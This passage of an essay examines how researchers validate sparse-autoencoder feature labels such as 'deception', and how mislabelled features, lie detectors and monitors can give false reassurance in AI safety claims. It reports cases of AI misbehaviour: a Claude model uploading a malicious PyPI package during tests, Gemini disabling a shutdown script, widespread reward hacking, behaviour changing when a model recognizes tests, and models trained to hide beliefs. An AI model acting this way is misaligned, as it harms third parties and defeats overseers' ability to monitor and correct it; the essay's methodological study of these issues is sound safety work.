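
*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) mentions a much stricter test. A language model predicts the features' activations from their labels, and the original model runs on those predictions in place of the true values. If the labels capture when features are active, the original model should still work. Researchers who tried this got mostly negative results. But small errors across many features may add up, so these results don't show that any particular label is wrong.

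### Intervene at normal strengths, with matched controls

Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score was very low, so it is worth seeing what it measures. They steered with each feature at several strengths and counted how often a language model found the labelled concept in the output:

faithfulness = (best share − share with the feature at zero) / (1 − share with the feature at zero)

If the concept appears in 10 per cent of the outputs with the feature set to zero and in 25 per cent at the most effective strength, the score is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17.

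So even at the strength that worked best, steering with the average feature did little to bring up the concept in its label. Some of these labels may still describe inputs correctly, as "primary" did for feature 9508. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers didn't check whether the steered text was still grammatical. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept. A worse problem for "deception" is that the measure would count a story about a confidence trickster as a success.

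To test a claim about mechanism, researchers should remove the feature where it is already active, which also keeps its strength within the normal range. For "deception", they would collect lies that the model tells without steering, set the feature to zero, and count how many lies remain. They should compare the result with the effect of removing another feature that is equally strong at the same token. They should also measure the model's fluency and its accuracy on questions where it has no reason to lie, since removing something the model needs for all its answers might also stop the lies. *Case Study* finds that researchers hardly ever measure such side effects.

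Testing a feature by removing it from thousands of texts, one at a time, is slow, so researchers benefit from stopping once the evidence is clear. With ordinary statistics, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces false positives, because chance alone will eventually make a result look significant. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* describes a method that allows early stopping without this problem. It keeps a running score for each feature, like the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that removing the feature matters. If the feature isn't needed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher keeps looking. A further step limits the expected share of false discoveries across a whole dictionary of features.

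### Repeat with another seed and another method

Most entries in an SAE may not reappear when researchers train it again from a different seed, so they should test a label on more than one SAE. They should also check the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, by repeating the tests on the same SAE with new seeds, applying them to artificial SAEs with known right answers, and checking whether they could tell different stages of training apart. Two of the tests failed in several ways, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Researchers should also compare scores with a baseline, since the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues built did almost as well as normal ones.

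A different method could be a probe, a classifier that researchers train on activations from texts they have already sorted into lies and honest statements. Campbell and Fiske's requirement would then be that a "deception" feature should agree more with a "deception" probe than with a "fiction" feature from the same SAE.

But the two methods are independent only if they don't share a flaw. If researchers train the probe on lies full of words about deceit and honest texts without any, the probe will also learn to detect the vocabulary. Its output will match the feature's almost perfectly, even though both track vocabulary rather than deception. Researchers therefore need the four kinds of text in the invented example to train a probe as well as to test a feature.

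### Publish what would refute the label

According to *Case Study*, most papers on SAE features don't state what result would count against a label. They rely mainly on the texts that activate a feature most, which is circular evidence when the label comes from those texts. In the invented example, the researcher could announce before seeing the table that they will drop the label "lying" if the effect of lying is below, say, 50 points, though the exact number matters less than choosing it beforehand.

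When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl list three possible reasons: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory about the attribute is wrong, or the experiment was a bad one. Someone who wants to save the label "deception" could use any of the three. For example, they could call the 88 accurate reports of fraud a badly designed sample, or decide that deception was never about lies in particular. Cronbach and Meehl allow such repairs, but only if researchers then test the new version on new data. A researcher who sensibly changes the label to "words of deceit" also needs new data, because the new name came from the 400 texts and those texts can't also confirm it.

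For a positive result, they recommend reporting the proposed interpretation, how well it is supported, and the evidence and reasoning behind it. A published label usually gives only the interpretation, sometimes with a score. They also prefer saying how valid a test is to simply calling it "valid". For instance, if a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is unrelated to such knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. The 84.5 and 4.5 points for the invented feature are informative in the same way.

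### Who pays, and who knows the true answers?

One run of the model gives the activations of every feature in a dictionary, so the same 400 texts can test all the features labelled "deception", along with any that have other labels but track lying better. If researchers pick the best of these features, they need new texts to test it. Using a separate set of 400 texts for each label in a dictionary of 34 million entries would take 13.6 billion texts. With shared texts, the work of input testing depends mostly on the number of concepts. Interventions take more computation because each feature needs its own runs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five ways to score labels with less computation. One is based on interventions, and the paper reports that it could explain features that other methods missed.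 Scores like these are enough for most labels in a dictionary, and the full procedure is worth running for the few that somebody intends to rely on.

Psychology's experience suggests that cost isn't the only obstacle to testing labels. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that the term "construct validity" is everywhere but few researchers do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Schimmack adds that without valid measures, even results that replicate are uninformative.

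All these tests also require deciding which texts contain a lie, usually with a language model. Puri and colleagues compared ratings from the cheaper GPT-4o mini with those from GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93 per cent of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the labelled concept, 79 per cent of those in which it found the concept clearly, and only 45 per cent of those in between. Because texts without the concept were about twelve times as common as clear examples, the 7 per cent disagreement on them amounts to some 16,000 texts, compared with fewer than 20,000 clear examples. The procedure does discard any of those 16,000 that GPT-4o mini rated as partial matches. GPT-4o's own ratings may also be wrong.

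Human experts aren't a perfect standard either, so a test that disagrees with an expert might be right. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient "rigid", partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

Whether a model is lying depends on what it takes to be true. To test for lying, researchers can choose questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, and then change the prompt to give it a reason. A false answer is then probably a lie, though the new prompt may instead have confused the model.

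An imperfect standard can still be a good starting point for testing a label. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and people no longer use touch to correct them. For example, they gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A feature could likewise come to identify lying better than the people who sorted the first texts. Before trusting it over their judgements, we would need to show that it helps explain cases on which they disagree and predicts model behaviour that their judgements don't.

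## What does a wrong label do to a safety claim?

Labels need testing most when somebody wants to draw a conclusion about safety from them. Suppose a developer monitors entry 7051, labelled "deception", while a model answers questions. The entry stays at zero, and the developer reports that the model wasn't deceiving anyone. Written out, the argument is:

1. Whenever the model deceives someone, its deception mechanism is active.
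2. Entry 7051 is the model's deception mechanism.
3. Entry 7051 was inactive while the model wrote these answers.
4. So the model deceived nobody in these answers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the developer has observed only premise 3. Premise 2 comes from the label. Premise 1 sounds like a definition but assumes that the model has a single mechanism for deceiving people.

### Which premise fails

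If the model misleads people in several unrelated ways, "deception mechanism" refers to several things, just as "jade" refers to two different minerals. Premise 1 then fails, because one mechanism can be active while another is not. Premise 2 is false if nothing in the model fills the role of a deception mechanism, just as no planet filled the role given to Vulcan. It is also false if entry 7051 corresponds to something real that responds to words like "fraud" rather than to deception, as the coffee-and-coffin feature responds to "coff".

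A shift in meaning, as with "dephlogisticated air", is harder to notice because each premise can be true on its own. Premise 1 is true if "deception mechanism" means whatever makes the model deceive people, and premise 2 is true if it means the entry that is active on texts about deceit. If no single meaning makes both premises true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The SAE can also make premise 3 misleading. For example, because of feature absorption, the "starts with S" entry in an SAE for Gemma 2 was inactive on "short", even though the model did represent that the word starts with S.

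All these errors can produce false reassurance. A false accusation results when someone infers deception from the entry's activity. That inference needs a different premise, that entry 7051 is active *only* when the model deceives someone. Even a correct claim about the mechanism doesn't guarantee this, since a part that contributes to every lie might also help the model write dialogue for a swindler.

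A wrong label can falsely reassure a developer, who may then release a dangerous model. It can also raise a false alarm, which may lead the developer to suppress a feature that was helping the model warn somebody. After enough false alarms, people stop investigating.

### What silence is worth

In the invented example of 400 texts, the "deception" feature was active on 92 of 100 lies that came with words of deceit, but on only 8 of 100 lies without them. For honest texts, the figures were 88 and 3. Suppose these rates also hold for a model's own answers, and that 100 of every 1,000 answers are lies. What the developer can conclude then depends on the kind of answers the model gives:

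| Which answers use words of deceit | Chance of a lie if the feature is silent | Chance of a lie if it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lies | 8 of 881 (0.9%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| None | 92 of 965 (9.5%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| All | 8 of 116 (6.9%) | 92 of 884 (10.4%) |

A developer who relied on the usual comparison would use the first row and believe that silence had cut the risk from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But a model is unlikely to write "fraud" or "pretended" when it misleads a user. If its lies contain no such words, the second row applies and silence leaves the risk at 9.5 per cent. The developer sees a reading of zero in both cases. Monitoring more answers won't help, because the silent ones will still include 92 of every 100 lies.

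The third row might describe a model that answers questions about fraud cases. When the feature is active, the chance of a lie rises only from 10 to 10.4 per cent, so someone who treated activity as proof of lying would make 792 false accusations for every 92 correct ones.

The general rule is

odds of a lie after silence = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

where s is the share of lies that activate the feature and f is the share of honest answers that do. In the first row, the odds shrink to 0.08/0.97, or about a twelfth of what they were. In the second they shrink by only 5 per cent.

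### What was the model thinking?

Developers already draw conclusions from named internal states. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". The model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

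One such investigation examined cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company said it should have avoided "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

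The best evidence for this change of mind doesn't depend on naming anything inside the model. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, for about 1 per cent of its actions, the model had clearly said in its reasoning that the system was real. When the investigators replayed one decision with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

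Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, and the second tool compares an activation to the average activation before a given word. Where the model called its environment simulated, 11.6 per cent of positions had activations resembling those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps", slightly more than the 8.2 per cent in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the verbalizer's text suggested that the environment was real.

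The company said only that these results "weakly suggest" a gap between the model's statements and its internal state, and called them inconclusive on their own. That caution is justified, partly because the word "real" is ambiguous. According to one of the verbalizer's sentences, the model had confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded", and in another a cryptocurrency wallet was real and funded. These sentences would show that the model doubted its own story only if "real" meant "outside the simulation", but it might just mean "working".

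The verbalizer also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that this may have an innocent explanation, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the verbalizer may have simply described it. In a similar analysis of another model, the investigators found a stable signal of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model argued for going on, and no reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop. But this comparison can't rule out the innocent explanation, because the answers where the model chose to stop contained no argument for continuing. A better control would be answers in which the model argues just as strongly for continuing and the environment really is simulated.

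Internal evidence is still needed. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the chain of thought and found that it would not have caught what Mythos 5 did, because it treated the model's written claim to be in a simulation as true. A tool that reliably detected the model's doubts about that claim would have been useful.

### Labels in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Its companion page, *Section 4b*, describes the monitoring pipeline, which sampled transcripts, flagged those in which such a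 feature reached the 99th percentile of its activity, grouped them, and filtered for concerning behaviour.

This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading, because the reader still judges each one and a wrong label only wastes some of their time. It would be a poor way to show that the other transcripts are honest. If the percentile is calculated from the same set of transcripts, the pipeline flags about one in a hundred for each feature, however the model behaves. With 10,000 transcripts, it would flag about 100 for "deception" whether the model deceived someone in none of them or in 500.

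### Do models know that they are cheating?

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for, for example by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50 to 96 per cent of their attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. It also reports an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour, and probes that detect it. The paper puts "know" in quotation marks in the main text but not in the title. A few months earlier, Transformer had used the word in a headline about a different model, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

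The signal is a direction that the researchers found by difference in means, using simple artificial examples of code. In general, this method takes one average activation over examples that show a behaviour and another over examples that don't, and subtracts:

w = average(h with the behaviour) − average(h without it)

The direction w picks up any difference between the two sets, intended or not. To interpret it, the researchers looked at the internet passages that activated it most. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another was about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Passages like these support the input claim that the direction responds to *descriptions* of cheating by someone or something other than the model.

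The probes provide better evidence. Goodfire reports that the probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. So the signal seems to track the models' own behaviour. But "know" implies that the model represents what it is doing as against the rules. The signal might instead track something that usually accompanies cheating, such as attention to how a grader works. Researchers could test this by having a model copy a remembered solution under two sets of instructions, one that forbids copying and one that allows it. If the signal reflects the model's knowledge that it is cheating, it should be much weaker when copying is allowed.

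A probe that finds exploits is useful to someone who wants to stop a training run full of them, whether or not the model knows what it is doing. But whether the model knows matters to someone who concludes that it is dishonest.

The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring when cheating is common. If 96 per cent of attempts were hacks, and a probe caught 92 per cent of hacks and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of honest attempts (these rates are again invented), an attempt that raised no alarm would still have a 66 per cent chance of being a hack.

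### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need examples of models lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving), a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the available examples may not be lies. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe what it says, or it may produce the sentence by reflex. The study examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

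They therefore trained 13 models whose chain of thought states the hidden belief. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised response, the researchers gave the model tasks in which it would matter. For example, the model translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "allée". The versions based on the stronger of two Qwen models acted on the trained belief in 78 per cent of such tasks. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to hold the same belief assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time.

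The researchers then tested detectors on these models and on models that they had simply told to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lies that a detector catches and the honest answers that it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the medians:

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
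| Did-You-Lie probe | activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | how far the model leans towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the belief was visible in the chain of thought, which gave this detector an advantage. The study doesn't show how well any detector would work on a model that hides a belief without writing it down, which is the case that worries Lindsey.

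The threshold explains part of the drop. For the Apollo probe, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still carried some information about lying, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary prompts no longer separated lies from honest answers. Thresholds can also go wrong in simpler ways. The original paper on this probe reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms, but the share caught fell to 73.2 per cent after Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.

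Genuine belief is too simple an explanation for the detectors' failures. When instructions rather than training produced the same denials about gender, the Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors were close to chance even on the instructed denials, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie however it is produced. All 13 models also came from two closely related Qwen models, and lies that emerge in other ways may be easier or harder to detect.

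Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they can serve as one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope requires only a moderate signal. An example of the strong hope is a claim that there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, though it might have the goal without being aware of it. If the prior chance of a lie is 50 per cent and the detector has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm supports a claim that strong only if the detector catches about 95 per cent of the relevant lies. If the Did-You-Lie probe had the same false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught 31 per cent of lies, and the absence of an alarm would lower the chance of a lie only from 50 to 41 per cent. The researchers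 conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and the weak one is still plausible.

These detectors were trained on examples of lying. A dictionary feature labeled "deception" because it activates on stories about swindlers has an even weaker link to a model's own lies, so its inactivity is weaker evidence that the model isn't lying, at least until someone measures how reliable that evidence is.

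### Does a detector need a true name?

The rule for updating the odds contains s and f but no label, so researchers who know how many lies a detector catches and how often it raises false alarms can use it without knowing what it detects. This is the strongest reply to much of the worry about names. It fits the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works on specific safety problems and judges its methods by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

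Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests designed to reveal it, but the model had also become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The method did not require a detailed account of how Claude recognizes a test.

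Classifiers built from SAE features also mostly failed to work better on unfamiliar data, although the DeepMind team had expected them to because people could understand what the features meant. This is direct evidence against the idea that a meaningful label makes a detector more reliable, at least with the labels and features available so far.

Simple methods can also prevent false accusations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, and a feature with that label could easily have supported the wrong conclusion. Nanda and colleagues read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

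Even so, names matter when researchers interpret a result. We can take the 8 per cent as a measure of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if subtracting the direction removed that suspicion and didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty. They also mention that several other directions stopped the model from talking about tests but didn't lead it to blackmail, whereas the successful one did. Researchers could have labelled all of these directions "evaluation awareness", but the label wouldn't have helped them decide which result to believe.

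Names matter even more for cases that nobody has measured. No one has a collection of lies by a highly capable model that is hiding a dangerous goal, so nobody knows s for those lies. Predicting that a "deception" feature will respond to them would be reasonable if the label were true in Boyd's sense, with a mechanism that keeps the feature and the behaviour together. Without evidence of such a mechanism, the prediction is a guess based on the feature's name.

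A pragmatist can answer that a wide range of tests is better evidence than a name, and for now this is right. But the tests have to differ from the conditions in which researchers built the detector. Nanda and colleagues warn that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark and fail on strategic deception. Developers should test it on lies that don't mention deception, on honest answers that mention it often, on lies that come from training as well as instructions, and on later versions of the model. They should also test it on models trained to evade it, which Cooney and colleagues didn't do and consider an important next step. If the detector passes all these tests, a developer has good reason to use it as a monitor, whatever its name. If it then detected nothing in a quite different kind of model, that would still be weak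 evidence that the model wasn't deceptive.

### Matching the words to the evidence

A safety claim is easier to judge when it reports a result instead of a label. The table's first row uses figures from the invented set of 400 texts, and its last row uses figures from Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5. The figures in the other rows are made up to show the form of such a claim.

| Kind of claim | Wording that the evidence could support | Wording that goes too far |
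|---|---|---|
| Input | "Entry 7051 was active on 92 of 100 lies with words of deceit and 8 of 100 without them." | "Entry 7051 detects deception." |
| Output | "Raising entry 7051 to twice its normal maximum increased false answers to these questions from 5 to 30 per cent. Random directions had no such effect." | "Entry 7051 controls honesty." |
| Mechanism | "Removing entry 7051 prevented 60 of 100 lies that the model told without steering. Removing an equally active feature prevented 4." | "Entry 7051 is the deception mechanism." |
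| Detection | "The probe caught 30 of 100 lies by models trained to hide a belief, with 1 false alarm in 100 honest answers." | "The probe can tell when a model is lying." |
| Belief | "In 44 of 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the verbalizer's text suggested that it was real." | "The model knew that it was on the real internet." |

People also make claims about what a model believes without having looked inside it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model is more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert "claims it knows to be false". If the evidence is that the model contradicts those claims when it isn't asked to assert them, the card could say that instead.

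According to the same card, monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception. This is better than saying there were none, because it describes the search. But readers also need to know how much the search would have missed. Suppose a monitor flags nothing, and each lie has the same independent chance of setting it off. If the monitor catches 92 per cent of lies, the chance that it would miss both of two lies is 0.08², or less than 1 per cent. If it catches 8 per cent, the chance that it would miss all of 36 lies is 0.92³⁶, or about 5 per cent. In the second case, the developer could report that it found no lies but that its monitor could easily have missed 30.
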